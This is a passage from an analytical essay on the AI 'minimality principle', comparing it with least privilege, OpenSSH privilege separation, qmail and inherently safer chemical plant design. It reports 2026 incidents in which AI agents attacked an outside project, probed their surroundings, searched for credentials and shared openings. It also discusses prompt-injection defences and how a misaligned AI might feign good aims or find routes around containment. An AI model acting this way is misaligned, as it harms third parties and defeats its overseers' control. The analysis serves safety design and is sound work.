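Ten searches carry a risk of 0.1%, and 10,000 carry a risk of 63%. A design that searches this way for every small decision is then hundreds of times more dangerous than one that does so only for major decisions. Reducing the number of searches always lowers the risk, and for up to about a thousand searches, the risk falls almost in proportion to the number.

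But independence is a poor assumption for one AI model. Every copy of a model has the same training behind it, so if one copy would exploit an opening, the rest probably would too. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that the system is badly disposed, that each search gives such a system an opening 1% of the time, and that it takes the first one it gets. A well-disposed system never causes a disaster. Then

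$$P_{\text{shared}}(n) = 0.05 \times (1 - 0.99^n)$$

| Searches | Independent risks | Shared disposition |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 5.0% |

These numbers are invented, but the two columns support different policies. With a shared disposition, a bad system has almost certainly had its opening after several hundred searches. We still don't know whether the system was bad to begin with, but the number of searches doesn't affect that. Cutting the count from 10,000 to 1,000 therefore does almost nothing, while cutting it from 1,000 to 10 reduces the risk by a factor of ten. "Rare" has to mean so few searches that a bad system would probably never get an opening, which on these numbers is well below a hundred over the system's whole life.

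A system that can't carry out the search poses no risk from it in either column. For a busy system with a shared disposition, this is a strong reason to leave the capability out rather than merely discourage its use. The reason is weaker if the system would need the capability only a handful of times.

Keeping the number of cross-domain searches low also makes it practical for people to check each one, a benefit the table leaves out. They could plausibly examine a hundred searches with care, but hardly 10,000. Yudkowsky wanted operators to validate the results of a cross-domain search before the system went any further. If their checks catch nine openings in ten, the chance of a usable opening falls from 1% to 0.1% per search, and a hundred checked searches carry about the same 0.5% risk as ten unchecked ones.

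In the shared model, a clean record is evidence of a good disposition. After 100 searches without trouble, the probability that the system is bad drops from 5% to 1.9%, and after 500 it is below 0.04%. These figures depend on the model's assumption that a bad system always takes its first opportunity. A bad system that waits for a better opportunity, or behaves well because it suspects a test, can build up the same record.

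The July incidents suggest that the risk is higher than the formula predicts. Agents at both OpenAI and AISI shared what they had found, so many agents could use an opening that one had discovered, and a group like that would reach the 5% ceiling sooner. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents reason, the more likely they were to join the message board. A single search that runs for hours may be equivalent to many short ones, so builders who count only the number of searches could badly underestimate the exposure.

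### Excess capability, or bad dispositions?

Someone could accept all of this evidence and still argue that the models may have had bad dispositions, and that developers should train better ones instead of leaving capabilities out. Anthropic restarted the July exercise from a point just before the attack on the open-source project. Mythos 5 went ahead with the attack in 83% of the replays, against 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. If the other models were skilled enough to begin the same attack, most of that gap comes from disposition. The hundredfold drop that OpenAI got from its production instructions is stronger evidence that disposition matters, because the model and its skills were the same in both conditions. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face break-in was as much a failure of alignment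 as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

The objection is largely right for the hacking tests. A model that couldn't hack would have been useless for the exercise, although nobody had asked for skill at deceiving strangers. The objection is weaker for the spreadsheet and the post, where the harm required both an ability and a willingness to use it, so removing either would have prevented it. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour, and that attempts to probe the surroundings became more common over part of one training run. A developer that relies entirely on a model's disposition has to prevent this in every training run. If the model had lacked the ability, the server would have been protected even though the training went wrong.

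AISI's figures can't separate the two causes either. GPT-5.5 completed no attacks, which could mean it was unwilling or unable to.

The reply assumes that builders can tell when an ability is missing, which is also difficult. AISI spent five months on the network that the Astra models broke into, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it. It regards even the December scores as a minimum. Tests can therefore miss an ability just as they can miss a bad disposition. The case for removal is still stronger in one respect, because an ability that really is absent stays absent in situations nobody tested. Good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another, as the conflicting results for Astra suggest.

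### Accidents by weaker systems

A system with fewer abilities may misread instructions, overlook side effects and break things that a more capable one would have left alone. OpenAI's coding simulation partly supports this worry, since the more capable Astra received fewer than half as many serious flags as Sol. But Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

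In the Hugging Face incident, agents strayed mostly on tasks they couldn't solve, and removing a capability makes more tasks unsolvable. If builders misjudge what a job needs, the system might look for a worse way to get the same result. A system with fewer capabilities should at least have an acceptable way to give up.

But poor understanding doesn't explain the behaviour of Mythos 5, which could often state that an attack would harm real people and then carried it out. It isn't clear that greater general competence would have helped. The objection is a good one against making a system generally weaker, but it is much weaker against removing one dangerous skill while preserving the system's understanding of instructions and consequences, if training allows builders to do that.

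### Defenders need the same skills

After the break-in, OpenAI recommended that organisations continuously attack their own systems with AI agents to find the gaps first. Hugging Face had defended itself with the help of GLM-5.2, an AI model from the company Z.ai, according to a headline listed in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. Attackers can use such models too. GLM-5.2 is an open model, and AISI found that its hacking ability was similar to that of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a developer removes this ability from its own assistant, attackers can still use other models, and the developer may lose customers to a competitor that keeps it.

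This is a good argument for giving the skill to some systems, but not to all of them. A firm can keep the skill in a specialised model, as in the earlier example of the yearly break-in test. Anthropic has similarly restricted access to Mythos 5 to selected cybersecurity partners. Such restrictions don't make the specialised model itself safe. Mythos 5 took nearly all of the unauthorised actions in AISI's July exercise, so whoever runs such a model needs unusually strong controls around it.

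Much defensive work also requires no skill at attacking. After the December tests, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take services off the internet that don't need to be there, fix known flaws within hours and keep tested backups. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. In the July exercise, the open-source project's maintainer kept the malicious code out by reviewing the change and rejecting it.

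## Least privilege and other rules of secure design

Computer security specialists have spent decades building systems from parts that nobody can fully trust. Several of their rules resemble the minimality principle, and Yudkowsky openly borrowed from their ways of thinking.

### The security mindset

In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held a card to send to the company, which would then mail the ants. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants in the mail. Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card. He argues that engineers mostly think about how to make things work, while security specialists think about how to make them fail.

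Some of his readers objected that good engineers study failure too. Another replied that engineers mostly prepare for accidental failures, such as a flood under a building, while security specialists prepare for failures someone causes on purpose.

Yudkowsky puts numbers on this difference in his dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about $10^{2400}$ possible inputs. Suppose that $10^{100}$ of them make it misbehave. The chance that a random input is one of these is

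$$\frac{10^{100}}{10^{2400}} = 10^{-2300}$$

so a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe. Somebody who understands the program might find one quickly. In Yudkowsky's view the enemy matters less here than the optimization, meaning any process that systematically selects for unusual states. A powerful AI searching for the highest score is such a process, even if nobody involved means any harm.

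His example in Arbital's *AI safety mindset* is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a general intelligence that maximizes a reward signal. Hutter imagined that AIXI's creators would control the signal and use it to train the system. Hutter's student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by taking control of the signal itself. AIXI would then be working as designed, because the design specifies only that it maximize the signal.

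Yudkowsky therefore wants AI designers to ask how a proposal fails, and to presume that it does fail until it has survived a sustained attack. He compares the two kinds of engineering in terms of logic. A bridge engineer needs one design that stands up. A security engineer needs a design that survives every attack its opponents can think of:

$$\exists d\ \text{Stands}(d) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \exists d\ \forall a\ \text{Survives}(d, a)$$

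The second statement is harder to make true and harder to confirm, because the next attack could succeed even after a thousand have failed.

Yudkowsky also treats odd failures as major bugs. If a strange case breaks an AI design, he takes that as evidence that the design itself is wrong, so patching the case isn't enough. Companies used to send automatic emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, presumably thinking that replies would vanish. Somebody registered the domain and received the replies, some of which contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A rule against using reply addresses they didn't control would have protected the companies even if they hadn't foreseen this. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, similarly treat every crash as a security flaw, however unusual its cause, because it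 shows that the code can behave in ways they didn't intend. Yudkowsky accepts that this approach would be a poor use of effort for an ordinary word processor.

### Saltzer and Schroeder's rules

In 1975 many widely used computer systems could not stop a determined user from reading other people's files. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out how to protect information on shared computers. In their example, an airline's reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for a flight. The airline might withhold that power from the reservation agent so that a police request for the list goes to the right level of management.

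"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" gives eight design rules, four of which are especially relevant to AI systems. Attack surface reduction, which came later, means removing places where an outsider can reach a system.

| Rule | In ordinary software | Counterpart in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | A program gets only the access its job requires | A coding assistant can change the files of one project and no others |
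| Economy of mechanism | The protective parts are simple enough to check thoroughly | A short conventional program enforces the limits, with no second large model to judge the first |
| Fail-safe defaults | The system refuses access unless somebody has granted it | The assistant works from an allowlist of tools, sites and methods |
| Separation of privilege | An action needs two keys from different holders | The assistant writes a change, and somebody else has to release it |
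| Attack surface reduction | The owner removes services and inputs that nobody needs | The assistant doesn't read email or web pages if its job doesn't involve them |

The German Enigma cipher machine shows why simplicity matters. Its designers made the scrambling more complicated by adding a reflecting wheel that sent each letter back through the other wheels. As a result, the machine never encoded a letter as itself, and codebreakers made great use of this. Arbital concludes from this example that an AI safety scheme with many parts is less likely to work, and that designers should prefer one simple enough to analyse mathematically.

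*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use at all and insiders may use only in an emergency. Yudkowsky wants the same default for an AI that discovers a powerful new method, so that it waits for an operator's approval before using it. If the AI may proceed until somebody presses a stop button, safety depends on the operator reacting faster than the AI can do damage.

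Separation of privilege is easy to get wrong with AI. If one copy of a model writes code and another copy approves it, the second check adds little protection, because whatever leads the first copy astray may well lead the second astray too. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in his dialogue, using the example of a password file protected by seven keys hidden in different parts of a disk. A thief who has found a way to read two of the keys has probably found a way to read all seven.

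Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguished protection from preventing mistakes. A safeguard that a user can deliberately bypass may prevent accidents, but it has little value against a systematic attack. An instruction in an AI agent's prompt to stay away from certain systems is a safeguard of this kind. A missing network connection is much closer to protection, although the July incidents showed that agents sometimes find a connection their operators had overlooked.

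### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

Least privilege is difficult to apply to a program that needs dangerous powers, such as OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Its server uses the machine's private key to prove the machine's identity, and it opens terminals for users. On Unix systems these operations require the powers of the superuser, an account with access to everything. The process that handled each connection therefore used to keep those powers for the whole session, so a single exploitable bug could give an attacker control of the machine.

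Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, divided this process into a small privileged part, the monitor, and an unprivileged part that does most of the work:

1. When somebody connects, the monitor creates an unprivileged child process. The child confines itself to an empty directory and takes on a user identity that nothing else uses.
2. The child handles all communication with the network, including anything an attacker sends.
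3. When the child needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a request. The monitor checks the request against a table of those allowed at that stage, some of them only once. If the request isn't allowed, the monitor shuts down.
4. Once the user has logged in, the child hands over its state and exits. The monitor starts a new child that has the user's own access and no special powers.

The child never receives the private key. When it needs a digital signature, it requests one from the monitor, which produces the signature and sends it back. An attacker who takes over the child therefore can't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

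Provos and colleagues needed only small changes to the existing code and found no noticeable loss of speed. The division limited the damage from security holes known from earlier versions, and from some that nobody knew about when they built it. This last result is the most impressive, because nobody had to predict the particular bug. A hijacked child process can still waste the machine's resources, however, and an attacker can probe the requests that the monitor accepts, so the monitor must accept as few kinds as possible and check each request.

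A company could arrange its coding assistant in the same way. The assistant would write and test code without access to the live service, and a short conventional program would hold the key for publishing new versions. On request, the program would check that the tests had passed and that the change touched only permitted files, then publish it without revealing the key. This would work because publishing is one well-defined operation. It would work much less well for an assistant that negotiates with suppliers, since no short program can check whether a letter is manipulative.

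### Bernstein's objection

Daniel Bernstein wrote qmail because he was tired of the security holes in Sendmail, then the most popular mail server. *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (Bernstein, 2007) reports four known bugs in the 1.0 releases, none of them a security hole. By then, more than a million internet mail servers ran qmail or a slight variant of it. In 1997 Bernstein had offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in qmail, and he raised the offer to $1,000 because nobody had claimed it.

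He had also come to believe that least privilege is "fundamentally wrong". His example is a small program in the Netscape browser that looked up the internet addresses of websites. Other researchers had blocked its access to the disk, which it didn't need. But a bug still let an attacker take over the program, alter the addresses it returned and steal the user's web connections. The programmers had to fix the bug even with the restriction in place.

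Bernstein recommends three other ways to make progress: writing code with fewer bugs, writing less code, and reducing the amount of *trusted* code, by which he means code that could violate the user's security requirements if it misbehaved. If $r$ is the number of bugs per word and $T$ is the number of words of trusted code, then

$$\text{expected bugs in trusted code} = r \times T$$

Suppose a computer has 10 million words of code with one bug per 1,000 words, or 10,000 bugs. If programmers cut the bug rate by a factor of ten, 1,000 bugs remain. If they also rearrange the system so that only 1% of its code is trusted, about ten of those bugs can threaten security, few enough to find with expensive methods.

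To make code untrusted, a designer must restrict more than its access to the disk. Bernstein's example is the part of Sendmail that extracts an address from an email. In 2003, a researcher found a hole in it that could give an attacker control of the whole server. Bernstein would let this code read only the one message and affect anything else only by printing one address. An attacker who took complete control of the code would then gain nothing, because they could only choose the address it printed, and whoever writes an email can already do that.

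Schneier (2007), in *Thoughts on the Security of qmail*, found Bernstein's paper very interesting and noted that some of it went against conventional security wisdom. A later review under the same title as the paper, *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2018), accepts his overall argument but doubts his claim that least privilege brings no progress at all. *Qmail retrospective* (2025) defends damage limitation more directly, with the example of an online shop that would much rather have an attacker crash its site than steal its customers' names, addresses and card details. Bernstein grants that least privilege might reduce the damage from some holes but denies that this brings anyone closer to a secure system.

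Bernstein's argument is strong for a mail server because a good programmer can make the trusted part small and then remove nearly all its bugs. Nobody can yet do this to a large AI model, whose behaviour comes from billions of trained numbers that no reviewer can read line by line. If a developer can't find and repair a bad disposition, limiting the damage matters more than it did for Bernstein. Developers can still use his preferred approach for the software around the model, as in the arrangement with the publishing key.

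The minimality principle resembles Bernstein's approach more than it resembles least privilege. Bernstein limits the amount of trusted code, and the minimality principle limits cross-domain searches, so that designers can thoroughly check the dangerous parts that remain. But Bernstein doesn't mind how badly untrusted code behaves as long as it can't hurt the user, whereas Yudkowsky would strongly object if the untrusted part were a mind planning an attack.

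### Where the comparison breaks down

Least privilege limits only permissions, while the minimality principle also limits capabilities and cognition. This difference hardly matters in ordinary software. An image viewer can't plan a network attack, so if it sends data to a stranger, an attacker planned it, and removing the viewer's network access stops it. A capable AI model may plan an attack itself, and may then look for ways around any restriction it meets.

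The word "capability" can cause confusion here. The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper defines it as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use some object, which this report calls a permission. A "capability-based" security system can therefore contain an AI that still has all its dangerous capabilities.

Ordinary security has at least one close relative of the minimality principle, which is the practice of hashing passwords. A programmer might encrypt the password file and hide the key, but the system can still recover every password, so an attacker might trick it into doing so. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the system can compare with a scrambled login attempt but can't turn back into the original. Hashing removes an ability the system never needed, whereas blocking access to the file limits a permission. Yudkowsky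 uses this example to distinguish the security mindset from "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them one at a time. With hashing, the argument that the system is safe no longer has to assume that nobody will ever read the file. He would still protect the file as a second line of defence.

Yudkowsky has a further reason not to rely on permissions alone. Arbital describes a program that performs a dangerous action only if it receives the right password. Its builder has proved mathematically that it rejects every wrong password. But the program compares passwords one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess with the right first letter. An attacker who measures these delays over many guesses can work out the password letter by letter. The proof didn't cover how long the program took to answer. Yudkowsky expects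 any safeguards that humans build around a much smarter system to have gaps like this, so he wants the first line of defence to be an AI that isn't looking for a gap, with the safeguards as a backup.

Permissions are much easier to enforce and check, though. An administrator can revoke a program's access to a folder in a second and then confirm that the program can't open it. Nobody can forbid a kind of thought as precisely, or easily confirm that a model has lost a skill. So a company that follows the minimality principle today will also need least privilege, even if it agrees with Yudkowsky about which should come first.

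### Is there an adversary?

In comments under the Arbital article, Paul Christiano questions how far the comparison with security extends. He separates two worries. In the first, builders tell a system to maximize something and dislike the result when it succeeds, as with AIXI's reward signal. He finds it reasonable to assume that a maximizer might maximize very well. In the second, builders train a system for one goal and get a system that pursues a different one. He thinks most serious people would agree that this is a problem, but he says the article doesn't show that it resembles defending against an intelligent attacker. He considers it much more speculative to assume that any impressive use of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, may produce a malicious superintelligence.

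According to the reply under the article, the second worry also calls for the security mindset, because a sufficiently advanced system with the wrong goal might deliberately pass for one with the right goal. Like a programmer who has closed every known security hole, builders who had fixed every difference they noticed would then have no good reason to think that none were left. The reply also cites human evolution, a simple search for reproductive success that produced people with many other aims. This example makes the second worry plausible, but it doesn't show how often training has such a result.

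Christiano also comments that many proposals for controlling AI would fail for mundane reasons, such as making a system 100 times as expensive to run. He would rather fix those problems first and adopt the security mindset once researchers know which approaches could work. He guesses that early cryptographers would have been right to do the same. This is a serious point against ambitious versions of minimality such as the behaviorist genie, which might be safe but too costly for anyone to build. It has less force against restrictions that add little expense or delay. OpenSSH's restrictions did not noticeably slow it, and a company can usually remove an unused network connection for free.

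Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, rejects the comparison with computer security more broadly. He argues that most fields are unlike security and that people don't use a security mindset in most of them, including raising children. In his view, the laws governing training don't react to a designer's precautions the way a burglar reacts to a new lock. He also thinks researchers have made enormous progress in getting systems to do what their designers mean, mostly by starting from large pretrained models that already tend to generalize sensibly from limited instructions.

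Commenters answered that training could produce an adversary even if the training process isn't one. Training searches through a huge number of programs for one that scores well, and the designers choose the data and the scoring rule before they know what the search will find. If most choices lead to a badly disposed system, the designers need to ask in advance how each choice could go wrong. One commenter added that parents think a little like security specialists when they childproof a house. Pope accepted that the security mindset is appropriate once somebody has created a misaligned AI. The remaining disagreement is about how likely training is to produce one, which an analogy can't settle.

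The minimality principle applies whenever builders can't rule out a bad disposition, however rare, which is a weaker condition than what either side claims. If Pope is right, leaving out an unneeded ability has less benefit, so builders should give up less to do it.

### Permission limits for AI agents

Deployed AI agents also face human attackers. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and an agent that reads the text follows them as if they came from its user. Developers have responded mostly with defenses based on the 1975 rules.

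In December 2025 OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, recommended "least agency", which means giving an agent no more autonomy than its task needs. This goes a little further than least privilege. Two agents might have the same access to a mailbox, but one drafts a reply when asked, while the other decides all day which messages to answer. The second has more agency, which gives an attacker more chances to influence a decision.

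Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, is more specific. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes input that an attacker could have written.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent with all three could read a malicious email, look up the user's bank details and send them to the attacker. That attack fails if the agent lacks any one of the three. If a job needs all three, Meta's rule calls for supervision, such as human approval of the agent's actions.

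CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, applies something close to Bernstein's rules for the address extractor. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another reads untrusted text, such as emails, but can't use tools and can only return data. A conventional interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break a security policy. A malicious email can therefore corrupt the data extracted from it, but it can't add a step to the program.

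The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as handling email, banking and travel bookings, some with planted attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, while an undefended system completed 84%. For many businesses, completing one-twelfth fewer tasks would be a reasonable tradeoff for those guarantees.

Progent, also from 2025, does not change the agent's design. It checks each call to a tool against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. Its developers first reported that it cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from about 41% to about 2%, with little loss of usefulness. This takes less work than rebuilding the agent, but it blocks only the calls that the rules forbid. If the rules allow payments to any account, an attacker can still redirect a payment.

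These measures all limit permissions, mainly to stop outside attackers. They do less to stop an agent that misbehaves on its own. CaMeL trusts the model that writes the program, so a model with bad aims could write a harmful program that the policies allow. AISI's July exercise arguably satisfied Meta's rule, because the agents could read untrusted pages and act on the internet but had no evident need for private data. Mythos 5 still used its internet access to try to get malicious code into a stranger's project. AISI could have prevented this with stricter permissions, by letting the agents download tools only from a fixed list of sites and send nothing anywhere else.

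## Removing a hazard or guarding against it

Permission limits restrict what an AI system can access but leave its dangerous abilities in place. Decades ago, chemical engineers faced a similar choice between fitting better valves to a tank of poison and doing without the tank, and they settled on a general order of preference.

### Inherently safer design

In 1974 a cloud of vapour exploded at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England. The plant converted only a small part of its raw material on each pass, so it had to keep a large quantity of hot, flammable liquid circulating under pressure. Three years later Trevor Kletz, an engineer at the British company ICI, gave a lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", published in 1978. He asked whether chemical plants needed so much dangerous material.

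Engineers now call this approach inherently safer design. In *Inherently Safer Design*, an overview from AIChE (2012), the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, Dennis Hendershot lists four strategies. The examples here are mostly from Kletz's *Inherently Safer Plants*:

- **Minimize** the amount of dangerous material. A long, thin tube can sometimes replace a large reaction vessel, so a leak releases much less and somebody can stop it by closing a valve.
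- **Substitute** something safer. Waterworks can adjust the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid. They can't overdose the water, because any excess gas doesn't dissolve.
- **Moderate** the conditions or the form of the material. Alfred Nobel made nitroglycerine safer to handle by absorbing it into an inert substance, and a later AIChE article counts the result, dynamite, as an early case of inherently safer design.
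- **Simplify** the plant. One plant had two valves on different floors, so two people had to coordinate to operate them. Moving one valve next to the other removed the chance of a misunderstanding.

The shortest version of the minimality principle, "the least amount of the least dangerous cognition", combines minimization ("the least amount") with substitution ("the least dangerous").

Engineers rank these strategies above every kind of guard. For example, building with a material that can't burn is an inherent measure against fire. Fire insulation is passive because it works without anybody switching it on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. A water spray is active, and its valves may fail to open. Training staff to respond to a fire is procedural, and people forget their training. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*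 (2026), international safety standards use a similar order, with safe design first, then guards, then information for users.

Kletz did not want to ban plants with large stocks of dangerous material. Some hazards are inseparable from the product. Petrol, for example, is useful because it burns. A change that reduces one hazard can increase another, so engineers call a design "inherently safer" only with respect to a particular hazard.

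### Bhopal

Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary made a pesticide in the city of Bhopal. One step produced methyl isocyanate (MIC), a very poisonous liquid that gives off heat when mixed with water, and the next step used it up. On the night of 2 December 1984, about 500 litres of water got into a tank holding 42 tonnes of MIC, according to ARIA, a French government database of industrial accidents.

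The plant had several guards against this. A refrigeration unit should have kept the tank cold, but staff had drained its coolant for use elsewhere. A scrubber should have neutralised escaping gas, but it had been off for three weeks. A flare should have burned whatever the scrubber missed, but it had been out of action for three months, as Broughton (2005) describes in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*. The plant also had an emergency water curtain, but it was not designed for a release of this size and corrosion had probably weakened it, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012).

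More than 40 tonnes escaped. IChemE's *Lessons Learned Database* gives an official death toll of 2,153, while Broughton estimates that 3,800 people died immediately and cites figures of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days.

On paper, several guards look very reliable together. If three guards are each out of action one day in a hundred, and the outages are independent, all three are out together on

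$$0.01^3 = 10^{-6}$$

of days, or about once in 2,700 years. But at Bhopal the outages had causes in common. The plant was running at a quarter of its capacity, and its owners had been trying to sell it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, an article on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, criticise the habit of multiplying small failure probabilities in this way and then ignoring the result.

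Kletz argued that storing MIC was convenient but not essential. If the plant had used it as fast as it made it, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe, according to Chemical Processing's *Trevor Kletz and Inherent Safety*. That is roughly one ten-thousandth of what actually leaked. In 1985 DuPont began making MIC at a site in Texas without storing any.

Investigators also blamed management for staff cuts, poor maintenance and ignored safety concerns. Better managers might well have kept the safeguards working, but without a full tank, the city would have been much safer even under the same managers.

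Safer designs don't always spread, even when they save money. Kletz describes a compact rotating device called Higee that could halve the cost of distillation equipment and hold much less hazardous liquid. Hardly anyone bought it for distillation, because the saving was a small part of each project's budget and no manager wanted to risk a delay. AI developers who consider leaving out an ability face a similar decision, and leaving it out often wouldn't save them money.

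### Inherent safety in machine learning

In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), Kush Varshney applies inherently safe design to machine learning. He illustrates the idea with an airship that contains no hydrogen, as opposed to one with equipment to stop its hydrogen from igniting.

Varshney was concerned about the hazard of a model learning a pattern that holds only in its training data. Suppose a model learns to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays, and the hospital with the sickest patients prints a label in the corner of its images. The model may learn to look for the label. It would then do well on more images from the same hospitals and badly everywhere else. Varshney recommends using models that people can read, so that they can spot such a rule, and excluding inputs with no causal connection to the outcome. Both measures may reduce accuracy on standard tests. Varshney and Alemzadeh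 (2016) add in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that explaining a complicated model afterwards doesn't make it inherently safe, because the explanation isn't the rule the model uses to predict.

Few later systems have met this standard. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) calls inherently safe AI a distant prospect and turns to safety margins and safe ways of failing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on how developers of advanced models should justify their safety claims, still puts removing hazards first but concedes that this may not always be possible. Kroll and colleagues, drawing on ordinary accident research, think AI researchers give too little attention to designing hazards out. They reject the focus on hypothetical future AI that motivates the Arbital pages.

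The meaning of "safe by design" has also shifted, and the term can mean either that a system lacks a dangerous skill or that it has good motives. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares it with filtering a model's training data so that the model never acquires a dangerous skill, which is close to the minimality principle. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) draws a different lesson from nuclear power. Early reactors had serious inherent weaknesses and relied on added safety devices, which the Chernobyl disaster showed can fail. The article therefore argues for building human values into a model throughout its training. Such a model would keep its dangerous skills but, if the training worked, would not be motivated to misuse them.

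### Directing, limiting and opposing

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* separates these two meanings from each other and from guards. Directing means the AI wants to do the right thing in some domain. Limiting means the AI doesn't think or act in domains where it isn't aligned. Opposing means people assume the AI would do the wrong thing if it could, and try to stop it from succeeding. The table applies each approach to Arbital's two examples and adds the nearest equivalent in a chemical plant.

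| Approach | Internet access | Shutdown button | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing | The AI has full access and uses it well, because it wants good outcomes and understands which actions lead to them | The AI wants the button to exist and to reflect its operators' decisions | No clear equivalent |
| Limiting | The AI suddenly gets a connection and does nothing with it, because its programmers haven't approved the internet as a subject | The AI doesn't think about the button | No stored MIC |
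| Opposing | The AI's computers have no connection and sit in a metal cage that blocks radio signals | A big red lever cuts the electricity if the AI fails to shut down | Scrubber, flare and water curtain |

Directing requires more for the button than the table shows. The AI must not want to influence whether the operators press it, and must not want anything to follow a press except an orderly shutdown.

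Directing an AI, or giving it good intentions, has no clear industrial counterpart, because a poison has no intentions. The closest is probably a well-trained and conscientious operator. But industry ranks training and procedures last, while Arbital puts directing alongside limiting, above every guard. Arbital's ranking assumes that builders have successfully directed the AI. Nobody can yet verify the dispositions of the models of 2026, so relying on their good motives is more like relying on staff training than on removing the hazard.

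The case for removing the hazard is stronger in AI than in chemistry, because a capable AI may look for weak points in its containment, which MIC doesn't do. But verifying that an AI lacks a certain kind of thought is much harder than verifying that a tank is empty.

### Searches that should not run

Arbital's preference for directing and limiting follows from the non-adversarial principle. If an AI is viewed as a search, the principle is that its builders must not run any search that would hurt them if it succeeded, even if they expect it to find nothing.

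Suppose builders disconnect an AI from the internet, and the AI looks for a way to get online. The builders are safe only if it fails. They can close every route they think of, but the AI may consider routes they haven't imagined. Arbital mentions an AI that sends mobile phone signals by carefully timing its use of memory, and notes that even this route is no longer unexpected, because somebody has written it down. Even if the search fails, the builders have used computing power on an attempt to defeat them. Arbital compares this to building a toaster with one element that heats the bread and a tiny refrigerator that cools it.

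The rule doesn't forbid using AI to look for security holes. A company that tests its own network wants to find the holes so that it can repair them. AISI's July exercise began as a permitted search but became a forbidden one when Mythos 5 started looking for ways to get malicious code into a stranger's project.

The omnipotence test extends the same idea. Builders ask whether their AI would hurt people, or try to defeat their safety measures, if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, they have built the wrong AI, even if it is too weak to do any harm today. Arbital compares such an AI to a space probe whose software would crash if all the planets lined up. NASA would fix the fault without first working out whether that will ever happen. In a milder version of the test, designers assume that the AI will unexpectedly get internet access.

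The omnipotence test exposes a weakness in a crude reading of the minimality principle. A model that would break into servers if it knew how fails the test, because only its lack of skill makes it harmless. An AI that is limited in Arbital's sense can at least pass the Tuesday version, since it wouldn't act in a newly opened domain until its programmers approved. Removing a skill therefore protects people from the model as it is now, but gives no assurance about what the model would do if it regained the skill.

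Nobody can make an AI omnipotent to test how it would behave. The closest available test is an experiment like PropensityBench, which gives models simulated dangerous tools. The standard is also so strict that few people would meet it, and societies manage partly by making sure that nobody gets unlimited power. Arbital's answer is that builders write an AI's algorithm and have no reason to write one that would hurt them. This is less convincing for models that acquire their dispositions in training, because builders can't choose the resulting motives directly.

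### Whether a limit can hold

One way to limit an AI is to let it think only about an allowlist of domains approved by its programmers, much like the fail-safe defaults of ordinary software. Another is epistemic exclusion, in which the AI reasons about the world generally but does not model some chosen part of it. The most ambitious example is the behaviorist genie, which is barred from modeling minds in detail.

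Knowledge of the excluded subject may be hard to separate from knowledge of permitted ones. Suppose an AI schedules computing jobs and its builders don't want it to know about its shutdown button. It notices that its work stopped four times last month, each time shortly after a staff meeting. To predict when jobs will finish, it needs some internal quantity that rises after staff meetings, and that quantity is in effect a model of the button. Arbital acknowledges this problem. The best explanation of what the AI observes includes a button, so a general search for good explanations will tend to find it. Nobody has shown how dividing the world into domains would prevent this in general.

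Even if the limit covers the right subject, the system may find the nearest route that nobody has blocked. If builders forbid a set of plans $B$, the system selects

$$\underset{\pi \notin B}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[U_k \mid \pi]$$

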